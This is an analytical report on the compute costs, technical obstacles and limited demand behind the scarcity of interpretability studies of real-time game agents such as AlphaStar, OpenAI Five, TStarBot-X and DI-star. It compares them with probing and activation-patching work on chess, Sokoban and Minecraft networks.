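AlphaStar was learning three races and Tencent's agent only one, the Zerg, so the difference per race was about tenfold. That was still too large for Tencent's exploiters to get the practice they needed. AlphaStar's exploiters regularly restarted from an agent trained on human games, then had a day or two to become effective again. At Tencent's speed, the same amount of practice would have taken more than ten days. With less practice, the exploiters could not keep up with the main agent, which settled within days on one of two simple early attacks. This happened in several repeated runs.

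They made the league work by giving it more human knowledge. Some exploiters began as specialists, trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Others continued training from earlier exploiters. The main agent also learned from hand-written rules, such as constructing certain buildings after seeing an enemy air unit. In the final 15 days, a change to the learning algorithm sped up its progress considerably.

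The finished TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two ranked Master and two Grandmaster. The conditions favoured the agent, since all the games were Zerg against Zerg on one map and it could see everything visible on the map without moving a camera. Twenty-four of the wins came against the two Masters, who specialised in other races but had to play Zerg. The Grandmasters, who regularly played Zerg, won one of their 12 games. One of them noted that the agent was poor at multitasking, much as Dario Wünsch had observed of AlphaStar.

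Tencent released the code and the trained weights. The network that chooses actions has about 17 million weights, and in some of the test games it ran on a laptop with a modest graphics card. It has an LSTM and receives no information hidden by the fog of war, so outsiders could have used it to study recurrent state in a partially observable game.

The hand-written rules make TStarBot-X an imperfect substitute for AlphaStar. Suppose an investigator finds a component that makes the agent prepare air defences in response to enemy aircraft. AlphaStar's network would have learned this from human games and its own experience, whereas TStarBot-X might do it because Tencent wrote a rule for it. The component would still be worth studying, but it would be poor evidence about what AlphaStar learned.

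Ruo-Ze Liu and colleagues built a much smaller open version, mini-AlphaStar, in 2021. They followed DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, reduced the settings so that training could run on a small scale, and published their code. Researchers can use mini-AlphaStar to experiment with AlphaStar's design, but it does not reproduce AlphaStar's strength.

### Obstacles other than computing power

Obtaining human games was a fairly small obstacle. AlphaStar learned from 971,000 of them before it started playing in the league, but they came from a public collection, and Tencent's team could use about 310,000 games. Turning the games into good training data took more work. One recorded command, for example, can mean "attack" or "set a meeting point", depending on what the player clicked. An agent trained to imitate actions in their original proportions beat a strong built-in opponent in 68% of games.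 When the researchers showed it common actions less often and rare ones more often, it won 85%. Han and colleagues write that AlphaStar's paper contains little discussion of this stage, so they had to find the solution themselves.

Finding such solutions is much slower when each experiment takes a lot of compute. Tencent compared versions of its league in week-long runs on 144 GPUs. Each run took about 1,000 V100-days, twice the compute of KataGo's whole 2019 run. Tencent still lacked the resources to repeat its 57-day run with different settings. DeepMind also saved compute when it tested which parts of AlphaStar mattered, by using one map, one pairing of races and shorter training.

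Outsiders also depended on the games' publishers. DeepMind could enter AlphaStar on StarCraft II's official ladder, but Tencent's researchers lacked the permission they needed from Blizzard to do the same. They invited ranked players to play their agent instead, so it could not get an official rank. Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, supported OpenAI's project, but an independent team could not have counted on the same help.

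Volunteers working on Go had fewer of these problems. The rules are easy to program, and AlphaZero's method needs no human games. Wu reports that several people trained programs from scratch to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU. Someone with modest equipment could therefore check that the code worked before asking others to contribute.

### What a reproduction would cost now

Rerun is the best guide to how much computation it would take to repeat OpenAI Five, because OpenAI trained it without changing the game or the network partway through. It used about a fifth of the original's computation and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. An outside team could not count on needing so little, because OpenAI had spent ten months finding the settings that Rerun used, and a new team might go through several failed runs before matching them.

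Multiplying Rerun's 56,000 GPU-days by a 2026 rental price would give a misleading total. Newer GPUs would need fewer days, but they would not run Dota 2's game code, which accounted for about 30% of the original spending. A better method could also save more than cheaper hardware. The improvement from ELF OpenGo to KataGo was about fiftyfold on the same type of GPU and took less than two years. A similar improvement is not guaranteed for Dota 2, where each test run takes longer and costs more.

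### Training costs compared with study costs

Most studies of a finished network use a tiny fraction of the computation that produced it. Consider the patching experiments on Leela Chess Zero. Testing each of 64 squares at each of 15 layers in 22,500 puzzles takes

64 × 15 × 22,500 = 21.6 million runs of the network.

One of Wu's two-day test runs for KataGo used the equivalent of about 2.5 billion evaluations, over 100 times as many. The networks differ, so the ratio is approximate, but a university group could clearly do the patching. Adapting open weights can also take little compute. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a version for small boards that a contributor trained further for a few months on a couple of GPUs.

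Some questions require training several agents separately, such as whether every AlphaStar would develop the same internal memory or whether that depends on chance. But one trained network is enough for probe classifiers and activation patching.

Cost therefore affected the research mainly by limiting who had weights to study. It is a good explanation for why there are no independent full-strength copies of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. It also fits the work on Atari, where training was cheap and outsiders ran causal interventions on agents they had trained themselves. Cost cannot explain why researchers did so little with the StarCraft II agents that became available. TStarBot-X's weights have been public since 2020 and DI-star's came later, but none of the studies of real-time agents described above intervened on either network.

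## Do hidden information, memory and speed make these agents harder to study?

Researchers may have left TStarBot-X and DI-star alone because a StarCraft agent is harder to study than a chess network, even when the weights are available. In chess, the board and a few facts such as castling rights contain everything that matters for the next move. A researcher can add a pawn to create a second position that differs in one known way, then use a strong engine to find the best move in both. The look-ahead experiment on Leela Chess Zero depended on positions that researchers could edit and whose best moves they knew.

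A real-time agent acts on a partial view of the game and on a recurrent state that reflects what it saw earlier. If an investigator edits only the current observation, it contradicts the network's memory. No program can reliably mark the agent's actions right or wrong, either. In a 2020 thesis on AlphaStar, DeepMind researcher David Choi explains that tree search, which works well in Go, is hard to apply to StarCraft. He puts the number of possible actions at 10²⁶ per step.

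Choi also gives an example of a plan spread over many actions. To use the Banshee aircraft well, a player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research the cloak that makes it invisible, and then attack and retreat at the right moments. Skipping any step makes the plan worse than not trying it. An investigator who looks at only one of these actions, such as starting a building, can't tell what it was for or whether it was a good decision.

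### Counting decisions and games

OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions a second for each hero, so a 60-second plan covers about 450 decisions per hero, or 2,250 for the team of five. By comparison, the longest study of Leela's look-ahead followed a line of play for only seven moves.

Since each decision matters so little, an investigator might measure an intervention by its effect on winning. Suppose a change to the recurrent state raises the win rate from p₁ = 50% to p₂ = 55%. The number of games needed with the change, and again without it, is approximately

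n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The whole experiment takes 3,120 games of 40 minutes each, which is 2,080 hours of play, or about ten and a half hours on a cluster that runs 200 games at once. Raiman and colleagues used 5,000 self-play games for their decoders, so OpenAI could have managed this experiment. But searching through the network this way would be impractical, because testing each of the 4,096 units in the LSTM separately would take about 6.4 million games.

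Investigators can measure the effect of a change without playing a game. The network gives a probability for each possible action, so they can run it twice from the same saved moment, with and without the change, and compare the probabilities. The patching experiments on chess and Go networks measured effects the same way.

The next action may reveal little about a plan, but there are useful measures between one action and a whole game. Suppose a team attacks the top tower within a minute in 20% of ordinary runs from a saved moment, and an intervention raises this to 60%. The same formula gives

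7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.16 ≈ 20

runs per condition, each a minute long. Large effects on specific behaviour are much cheaper to detect than small effects on winning.

OpenAI Five also produced a running estimate of its chance of winning. Berner and colleagues report that in the first game against OG, the estimate fell at about five minutes, when the human team killed several heroes, and reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five killed three opponents in a row. An investigator could measure how an intervention changes this estimate at any moment. However, the estimate depends on the same internal activity that the intervention alters, so it might change even if the real chance of winning stays the same. Playing out a sample of games would check this.

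The researchers also fed this recorded game to successive versions of Rerun. The later versions' estimates were close to the original's. Investigators can therefore use recorded games as fixed test material for recurrent networks, much as they use a set of positions for chess networks. Fast play adds decisions to analyse, but investigators can work through the recordings as slowly as they like.

### Hidden facts, available information and memory

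Partial observability causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a StarCraft player's scout sees eight enemy tanks and then dies. Two minutes later the enemy has 14 tanks, all hidden by the fog of war. From the sighting and the elapsed time, a careful player might infer that there are probably between 11 and 16. The agent's recurrent state may contain a similar estimate, only the memory of eight tanks, or nothing about tanks at all.

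What the agent could know has a formal name, the belief:

bₜ = P(sₜ | hₜ),

the probability of each possible game state sₜ given the history hₜ of the agent's observations and actions. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that computing this exactly is too expensive in practice, so agents learn their own summary of the history. That summary can leave out useful information.

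The published studies don't separate the effects of hidden information, memory and speed. Jaderberg and colleagues say that FTW has knowledge of a feature if a probe classifier can accurately predict the feature's true value from the agent's internal state. Low probe accuracy could mean that the agent forgot the value or that it never had a way to find it out. Raiman and colleagues attribute some of their decoders' mistakes to partial information and unpredictable opponents, but don't estimate how many.

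A better test for the hidden tanks would use a large set of recorded games. At each moment, the investigator saves the agent's observations so far, its recurrent state, and the true answer to the question "Does the enemy have at least ten tanks out of sight?" Three models then learn to predict the answer:

- The view model receives only the current observation.
- The memory model, a probe classifier, receives the current observation and the recurrent state.
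- The history model receives every observation and action so far. It stands in for what the agent could know.

The investigator measures each model's average error E on new games, using the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The share of the available information that the agent has kept is then

(E_view − E_memory) / (E_view − E_history).

If the errors are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40, the share is 0.15 / 0.25 = 60%. A probe classifier that is too simple makes the agent's memory look worse than it is, and a weak history model makes it look better.

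Three matched games would test the interpretation. The numbers here are made up:

| Game | Hidden tanks | Did the scout see tanks? | History model | Memory model if the agent remembers | Memory model if it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 14 | No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | None, because the investigator removed them after the scout died | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

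Games A and B have the same hidden army, but the agent's sightings differ, so a difference in the memory model's output between the two games is evidence of memory. Games A and C look identical to the agent, so if the output differs between them, hidden information has leaked into the test. Copying the recurrent state from game A into game B would then show whether the agent uses its memory.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2020) built something close to the history model for the original StarCraft. In *DefogGAN*, they trained a network on more than 33,000 replays of professional games to predict what the fog was hiding. They divided the map into a 32 × 32 grid with a separate layer for each of 66 unit types. On average, units occupied 141 entries, and a player could currently see 82 of them. A record of everything the player had seen so far correctly gave 109, plus seven that were out of date.

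DefogGAN found 81% of the occupied entries, only slightly more than the 78% in the record of past sightings. It improved more on the number of units in each place, with 44% less squared error. So in the tank test, a probe classifier that locates enemy units may only be reading remembered sightings. A probe that correctly estimates how much the army has grown is better evidence that the agent makes inferences. DefogGAN learned from human professionals, so an investigator would have to retrain it on games like the agent's own.

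In small tasks, researchers can compute the exact belief and compare it with an agent's internal state. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL* (2025) made such comparisons and describes the internal states of ordinary recurrent agents as different from the ideal belief. Agents with an added module that learns to predict future observations came closer. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an ordinary recurrent state has no particular place for uncertainty, and proposes a design with separate components for the estimate and its uncertainty. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five have no such division, so an investigator would have to search for both.

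Researchers can still study these agents despite the hidden information. A simulator has to keep track of what each player can't see, so the true answers are available as labels. Jaderberg and colleagues took the answers to their 200 questions from the game engine, and Jeong and colleagues took their labels from replays. The additional work is estimating what the agent could have known.

### Causal tests on recurrent networks

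Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban show that researchers can trace a plan through a network's recurrent state. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well without built-in search. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move.

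Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design and looked for plans in its memory. For each square, their probe classifiers predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as another possible answer. Classifiers that read the memory did far better than classifiers that read the board, a comparison that the OpenAI Five study lacked. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps while its network kept computing.

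Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They made 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. At chosen squares, the researchers added a direction w that a classifier had learned to the memory g:

g′ = g + w.

They added the direction for "never" along the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the walking levels by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and the pushing levels in 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

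The experiment counted a success when the agent took a worse route that the researchers had chosen in advance, so it didn't need an engine to supply the best move. Investigators could score a redirected tower attack in Dota 2 the same way.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested their own network of this kind on ordinary difficult levels. Their classifier predicted the directions of box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. To change a prediction, they altered the activity h as little as possible while raising the classifier's output p · h to a chosen level α:

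h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h).

This made the agent push the box in the intended direction 49% of the time on average. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure was 82.5%.

A similar classifier predicted the agent's own walking direction from its memory with an F1 score of 72%, but altering the memory to change that prediction changed the agent's direction as intended only 7% of the time. The decoders for OpenAI Five could have the same weakness.

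When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the Sokoban network, it usually formed a better one and followed that instead. Investigators who want to redirect a 60-second plan in Dota 2 may therefore have to keep applying the change over many decisions.

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described part of the planning algorithm. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and they identified 59 that store future paths. One, for example, is active on squares where a box will move right. Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

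The weights show that the network builds a plan by extending paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this account to make a prediction about larger boards, where the network would need to keep longer paths stable. They multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, and a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. This work reaches depth 5 on the scale of study, at least for part of the network.

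Sokoban is still a much easier subject than Dota 2. The playable area is 8 × 8 squares, all visible, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, and OpenAI Five has over 120 times as many. Size alone doesn't prevent study, since the Leela network that outsiders studied is also large. The main limitation of the Sokoban studies is that the network doesn't have to remember hidden objects. Its recurrent state holds a plan, so the studies don't show whether the same methods would find an agent's estimate of an unseen army.

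### A Minecraft agent with a partial view

Outside researchers have carried out causal interventions on at least one real-time agent with a partial view of its world. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with open weights, in *Interpretability in Action*. VPT has 250 million weights, sees the game in the first person and acts 20 times a second. It is not a champion-level player, and it completes its hardest task, making a diamond pickaxe, in about 2% of attempts.

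When it does succeed, it takes three to ten minutes, or 3,600 to 12,000 steps. Its network can refer back to only the last 128 frames, which is 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues found that the network attended most to the last three or four frames and a few important earlier ones, such as the moment when the agent finished a tool. They suggest that these frames help the agent track its progress through the task, but they call this speculative.

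The researchers' experience supports part of the argument that these agents were studied less because they are harder to study. They found it hard to recreate slight variations of a situation, and runs of the game were expensive. The agent also chooses its actions partly at random, so a single run can be misleading. At the start of one game, they gave it enough wood to make a crafting table, but it threw the wood away and went to chop down trees. They needed more than 500 further runs to see this again.

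Rewards were too coarse to show whether an intervention had changed the agent's behaviour. Comparing action probabilities and examining runs worked better. Removing the output of a single attention head changed the agent's actions only when the agent had been uncertain what to do. With a tree directly in front of it, the agent's probability of attacking was often above 99.99%, so interventions had little room to change its behaviour. Investigators therefore need to choose moments when the agent could plausibly do more than one thing.

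The researchers also edited the game, putting a villager in brown clothes under some leaves, with invisible barriers to keep him still. VPT attacked him as if he were a tree and killed him in about 30% of runs. This is a depth 1 result, and the idea came from known weaknesses of image-recognition systems, not from VPT's internals. But it shows that researchers can set up informative situations in a real-time game.

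The work on VPT was less deep than the work on Leela or Sokoban. Outsiders were able to intervene on the network despite its partial views and random actions, but these probably made it harder to use the interventions to explain how the network works.

### Do the tools suit the networks?

The networks' designs may also have made chess engines easier to study. Leela keeps separate numbers for each square, so patching one square has a clear meaning. Patching h4, for example, replaces what the network has computed about that square.

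AlphaStar has a mixed design. According to Choi, a transformer processes the units, convolutional layers process the map, and ordinary layers process single numbers. An LSTM provides memory, and a further network selects units from the list when an action requires them. How well patching works would depend on the part:

- In the transformer, each visible unit has its own set of numbers, much like a square in Leela. But units appear and die, so the investigator has to match the units in one run with those in another.
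- The convolutional layers keep numbers for places on the map, as Leela Zero does for points on the board.
- The LSTM combines everything into a list of numbers with no fixed connection to units or places.

The agent would most likely store its memory of an unseen army in the LSTM, where the tools are least precise. An investigator could replace its whole state with one from another game, but that would also replace everything else the agent remembers. It would be better to change only the directions that a probe classifier associates with the army, as in the Sokoban experiments.

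AlphaStar's huge number of possible actions is less of a problem than it seems, because the network chooses an action in parts. In simplified form,

P(action) = P(type) × P(units | type) × P(target | type, units).

An investigator who wants to know whether AlphaStar will build air defences can measure the probability of that type of action and ignore where the building goes.

The ladder study showed that activation patching doesn't require a transformer. The Sokoban network is convolutional and recurrent, and researchers have described its workings in more detail than Leela's. In the most successful cases, parts of the network correspond to places on the board. OpenAI Five's LSTM has no such correspondence, and neither do GT Sophy's four plain layers. The lack of one would make detailed work on them slower, but it wouldn't prevent the simpler interventions.

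### Easy agents and hard ones

If difficulty were the main reason for the gap, researchers should have studied the easier real-time agents more deeply. GT Sophy is a good test because it has no recurrent state and very little hidden information. Lap times also measure performance more finely than wins and losses. Yet there is no known causal study of GT Sophy, either by outsiders, who don't have its weights, or by Sony AI, which has them.

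| System | Memory between decisions | Hidden information | Weights available to outsiders | Causal study by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Sokoban networks | Recurrent state | None | Yes | Yes |
| VPT | 6.4 seconds of frames | Yes | Yes | Yes, but limited |
| TStarBot-X | Recurrent state | Yes | Yes | None known |
| GT Sophy | None | Very little | No | None known |
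| OpenAI Five | Recurrent state | Yes | No | None known |

TStarBot-X fits the difficulty explanation better, since its weights are public but nobody is known to have intervened on it. The comparison covers too few systems to show that difficulty was the reason. But among the systems with available weights, the ones outsiders have studied most deeply can see the whole board.

Difficulty is also a better reason to skip a full account of AlphaStar's strategy than to skip small experiments. For example, researchers could test whether FTW's teammate neuron affects its behaviour without an answer key, an estimate of hidden facts or a long plan.

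## Was there less demand to understand them?

DeepMind had FTW's weights and could have tested the teammate neuron easily. Perhaps nobody wanted the answer enough to run the experiment. But a lack of interest could explain any study that doesn't exist, so this explanation needs other evidence of how interested people were, such as how players use the programs, what funders pay for and which networks people download.

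### What players want from engines

Chess and Go players have a practical use for explanations. A club player can load a finished game into an engine, find the move where the evaluation dropped and see what the engine would have played. The engine shows the better move but not the reason for it, so explanations have a ready audience. In 2019 New In Chess published *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's style of play. McGrath and colleagues cite it, along with a study that used AlphaZero to try out alternative rules for chess.

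Chess and Go players had also named many of the concepts long before researchers began looking for them in neural networks. Researchers could take definitions of king safety and mobility from Stockfish and labels from annotated Go games.

StarCraft II offers less of this. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TacticCraft*, wanted to label games by tactic and found that the game has no standard names for tactics. They searched guides and match analyses from two community websites for recurring phrases, then worked with Grandmaster-level players to define eight tactics for the Zerg race. Language models then estimated how well each tactic fitted the build orders in a collection of about 50,000 replays. (A build order is the timed list of what a player constructs.)

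The missing vocabulary therefore made extra work, but a team of four supplied enough of it. Many studies wouldn't need it. For example, the game engine contained the answers to the 200 questions DeepMind's researchers asked about FTW, such as whether the agent held the flag.

A bigger difference is what players do with the programs. According to the instructions for DI-star, a user can play against it, watch it play itself or match it against the game's built-in opponent. The instructions describe no way to load one's own game to find the mistakes in it. Han and colleagues likewise hoped that TStarBot-X might serve as a sparring partner, a role in which a program is useful even if nobody understands it.

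Most public discussion of AlphaStar wasn't about understanding it. The timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* records that after DeepMind released the replays of its first matches in January 2019, people argued about whether the matches had been fair, whether the agent made good decisions and whether DeepMind had presented the results honestly. Some players did want to learn from AlphaStar. One asked on a StarCraft forum what unique strategies it used, a question that recorded games were enough to answer. The reply was "not too much", with two examples.

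Demand explains insiders' choices better than access or cost does. DeepMind had the weights of both AlphaZero and AlphaStar. For AlphaZero, it also had a former world champion as a co-author, chess concepts already written in code, and readers who would try the ideas in their own games. AlphaStar had professional advisers too, but DeepMind presented it as a milestone and afterwards used it mainly as a benchmark.

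### Where interpretability researchers went

Demand also comes from researchers who specialise in the internals of networks, most of whom now work on language models. Jucys and colleagues make this point when explaining why they chose a Minecraft agent, and argue that methods designed for language models need testing on other kinds of network.

Erik Jenner, who led the look-ahead study of Leela Chess Zero, considers its results interesting as science but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He attributes roughly 35% of his motivation to gaining experience in explaining complex algorithms. Another 20% was to find out whether networks learn to search without being built for it, and to have an example to study if they do. Much of the remaining 45% was that the project seemed fun and interesting, and he also wanted to improve his skills. A report that one of OpenAI's language models played chess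 well partly inspired the project.

Jenner's account partly supports the demand explanation. If the person who led a successful study of a chess network considers it only mildly useful, a safety researcher has little reason to spend longer on a StarCraft agent. But Jenner did the study anyway, which weakens the explanation. A game network can attract a good researcher without promising much for safety, as long as the researcher finds the game interesting and can get started quickly. Chess probably has an advantage here, since more researchers know it well enough to design a good experiment.

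Researchers are still interested in strategic games, but they increasingly study language models that play them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes probe classifiers that recover three things from a language model's internal activity during simple strategic games: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's type and the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium (in which players randomise between moves and neither can gain by changing strategy alone). Linear predictors trained only on the observations given to the model predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probes did, because that strategy is close to a count of past moves. They could not recover the opponent's type or the equilibrium, which suggests that the model had computed something from those observations.

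Language models also come with ready-made interpretability tools. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that people can often understand. The researchers downloaded autoencoders that others had already trained for Google's Gemma models and ran them on 1,800 recorded games. Anyone who wanted to do the same with a StarCraft agent would first have to train the autoencoders.

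StarCraft II has become a test for language models. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) contrasts its agent's written reasoning with AlphaStar's "opaque strategies". The written reasoning makes the agent easier to follow, but it isn't a record of the network's computation and may leave out what determined the agent's choice. Researchers who accept it as an explanation have less reason to examine the network.

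These agents also play at a much lower level. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests language-model agents against the game's ten built-in opponents, the strongest of which it equates with the bottom of the Platinum league. Even the weakest DI-star model is listed one league higher, at Diamond. The two kinds of agent can't simply be matched against each other, because the experiments used version 5.0.14 of the game and DI-star uses version 4.10.0.

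### Funders who wanted explanations

Some funders did pay for explanations of game-playing agents. DARPA, the American defence research agency, supported *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on judging what a trained agent can and cannot do.

In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded a StarCraft II project at the firm Cambridge Consultants. In *AI techniques in Gaming for C2* (command and control), Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues treat the player as a stand-in for a military commander who has to decide with partial information. They trained one network to predict where enemy units were hidden and another to classify the opponent's strategy, using 79,806 recorded games between people. They then tested which ways of presenting the predictions were most useful to non-experts. They write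 that they did not want to create "yet another AI super player".

The project shows there was demand for explanation in StarCraft, but its funders wanted an assistant whose advice a commander could understand, which a study of AlphaStar's recurrent state would not have given them.

Academic researchers had their own reasons for choosing small tasks. Liu and colleagues demonstrated their method for explaining agents on a fight between two mobile units and one defensive structure. The explanation divided the agent's play into advancing, surrounding the enemy, attacking, and alternating attacks with retreats, which a reader can check against a short recording. An explanation of a full game would be much harder to check, so a full-game agent is a poor choice for showing that a new method works.

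### DI-star

DI-star is the best case for telling a lack of demand from a lack of access, because anyone can download its weights. The Chinese company SenseTime released it through its OpenDILab project, which opened the code repository in July 2021. Like AlphaStar, it was trained on human games before reinforcement learning and uses an LSTM for memory. Ma and colleagues describe separate outputs for the type of action, the units that carry it out and the target.

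The developers' instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, offer six trained models:

- A supervised model, trained only on human games, plays at about Diamond level.
- The default reinforcement-learning model plays at "master or grandmaster" level.
- Four named variants also come from reinforcement learning and prefer different strategies. Abathur favours mutalisks, which are flying units. Brakk attacks early with zerglings and banelings, Dehaka builds roaches and ravagers, and Zagara attacks early with roaches.

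All six play only Zerg against Zerg. The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, even commercially.

The evidence for DI-star's strength is weaker than AlphaStar's ladder results. SenseTime (2022) announced that the agent had reached parity with top professionals "in multiple games" after five weeks of training and 100 million games against itself, but gave no scores and did not name the opponents. The more modest description, "master or grandmaster", also comes from the developers.

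Plenty of people have noticed DI-star. In April 2025 its repository had 1,264 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 119 forks, which are copies made by other users, according to Ecosyste.ms. DeepMind's AlphaStar repository, which has code but no known weights for the final agent, had 468 stars and 65 forks that month. By August 2026 DI-star had 1,391 stars and 126 forks, according to Good First Issue's *opendilab repositories*. OpenDILab's general toolkit for reinforcement learning had 3,637 stars and 437 forks, so more people were interested in building agents than in DI-star itself.

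DI-star drew most of its attention early, gaining about 31 stars a month up to November 2024 and about eight a month afterwards. Its code last changed in March 2025. Stars are a weak sign of use, and the instructions include a request for them "to help DI-star agents to grow up faster". Forking takes more intent, but many people never change the projects they fork.

Six searches of research preprints and one of the wider web found no study of DI-star's internals, though they could have missed a student thesis, work published only in Chinese or an unpublished experiment. The *‘AlphaStar’ directory*, an online bibliography, also lists no paper whose title mentions studying a StarCraft agent's internals. This is weak evidence, since a paper can contain such an analysis without mentioning it in the title.

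*TacticCraft* is the closest work those searches found. Ma and colleagues kept DI-star's weights fixed and attached a small network, called an adapter, to each output part. The adapter receives a list τ of nine numbers that describe the desired style of play: the eight tactics and an "unclassified" category. In the version that worked best, its output is added to the original scores:

new scores = z(s) + a(τ),

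where z(s) is what DI-star computes from the game state s. As the paper describes it, a(τ) does not depend on s, so the adapter pushes the choice of action in the same direction whatever is happening in the game.

Early in the adapters' training, the modified agents won 81% to 89% of their games against the strongest built-in opponent. After seven times as much training, the three versions tested won only 14% to 18%. Ma and colleagues think the agents had specialised in particular tactics at the expense of general strength. A constant push toward a tactic could do this, since even a good tactic is wrong in some situations. The experiment changes DI-star's choices after the network has computed its preferences, so it doesn't show how the network arrived at them.

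The project shows that outsiders could still run and modify DI-star in 2025, despite its old software. But the researchers thank its developers for detailed guidance and write that the work "would not have been possible" without them. A team that only downloaded the files might have found it much harder to get started.

### How much the missing studies prove

Outsiders have had the weights of a strong StarCraft agent for about five years and are not known to have examined its internals. This is good evidence that open weights are not enough to produce deep studies, but much weaker evidence that outsiders would have shown as little interest in AlphaStar's weights if they had been released.

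DI-star is a less attractive subject. It plays only one of the game's nine combinations of races, and not as well as the best people, so it is unlikely to give professionals new ideas. It is also less famous than AlphaStar, so a paper explaining part of it would interest fewer readers, and researchers take that into account when they choose a project.

The number of studies one should expect is small anyway. Outsiders have carried out five known sets of causal interventions on chess and Go networks. Suppose that DI-star attracted a fifth as much interest, so that one study would be expected by now. If studies appeared independently of one another, the probability of seeing none would be

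e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

If the game agents had attracted as much interest as the chess and Go networks together, the probability of finding no studies would be e⁻⁵, or less than 1%. The lack of studies therefore rules out equal interest under equal conditions, but it is consistent with either a little interest or none.

In practice, studies build on earlier ones. Jenner's team found no good tools for examining Leela and spent considerable time building them. Cruz and then Sandmann and colleagues followed up the results on the same public network, and the earlier work made their studies easier. Demand is therefore partly a result of earlier work, and the gap is partly due to chance. If a similar team had happened to choose DI-star, there might be a small literature on it by now.

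Such studies can also take years to appear after a network's release. Leela Zero's weights had been public for about six years before the ladder study, and Leela Chess Zero's for about six years before the look-ahead study. By that standard, it is too early to expect a similar study of DI-star, though almost time to expect one of TStarBot-X, which was released in 2020. However, the Leela studies were delayed partly because activation patching was not yet common, and DI-star was already available when the technique became common.

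### Other open real-time agents

Nexto is a strong open agent for the car-football game Rocket League. Its project page, *Necto*, ranks it in the top 0.12% of players in one-on-one matches and in the top 1% in teams of two or three. Gizmodo reports that software engineers and computer scientists built it in their spare time, and that players could train against it. Its makers abandoned a successor that did not improve, and nobody works on the project any more.

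Many people used Nexto, but some of them wanted to cheat. Someone connected it to Rocket League's official servers, and one suspected account rose from Diamond to Grand Champion in a day, according to *Rocket League AI Bot Deployed By Cheaters In Ranked*. The game's developer, Psyonix, banned accounts. It also asked the community that distributes such programs not to upload any more of this strength until it had a solution, according to MMOBomb's *Not Only Can Players Beat Me In Rocket League*. Chess sites have the same problem with engines, but nobody can withdraw Stockfish now. In a newer game, a publisher's objections can stop strong agents from becoming public.

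It is unclear whether anyone has examined the internals of Nexto, or of the agents that hobbyists have trained for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee and the racing game Trackmania. Their makers share results in videos and chat groups more than in papers, so an analysis could exist that other researchers haven't noticed.

When researchers do want to study a game agent, access can affect which one they choose. Jucys and colleagues chose the Minecraft agent VPT because it was among the most capable agents of its kind with open weights. They mention SIMA, a more advanced agent from Google DeepMind, which they could not study because it was not openly available.

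A newer agent removes several obstacles. In Generals.io, each player starts from a base called a general, spreads across a grid under fog of war and tries to capture the opponent's general. Turns last half a second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The agent also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

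Straka and colleagues trained their agent in seven days on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-days. KataGo's 2019 run took 513 GPU-days, although on older hardware. Straka and colleagues also released their training code and a fast simulator, so outsiders could train a similar agent even without the original weights.

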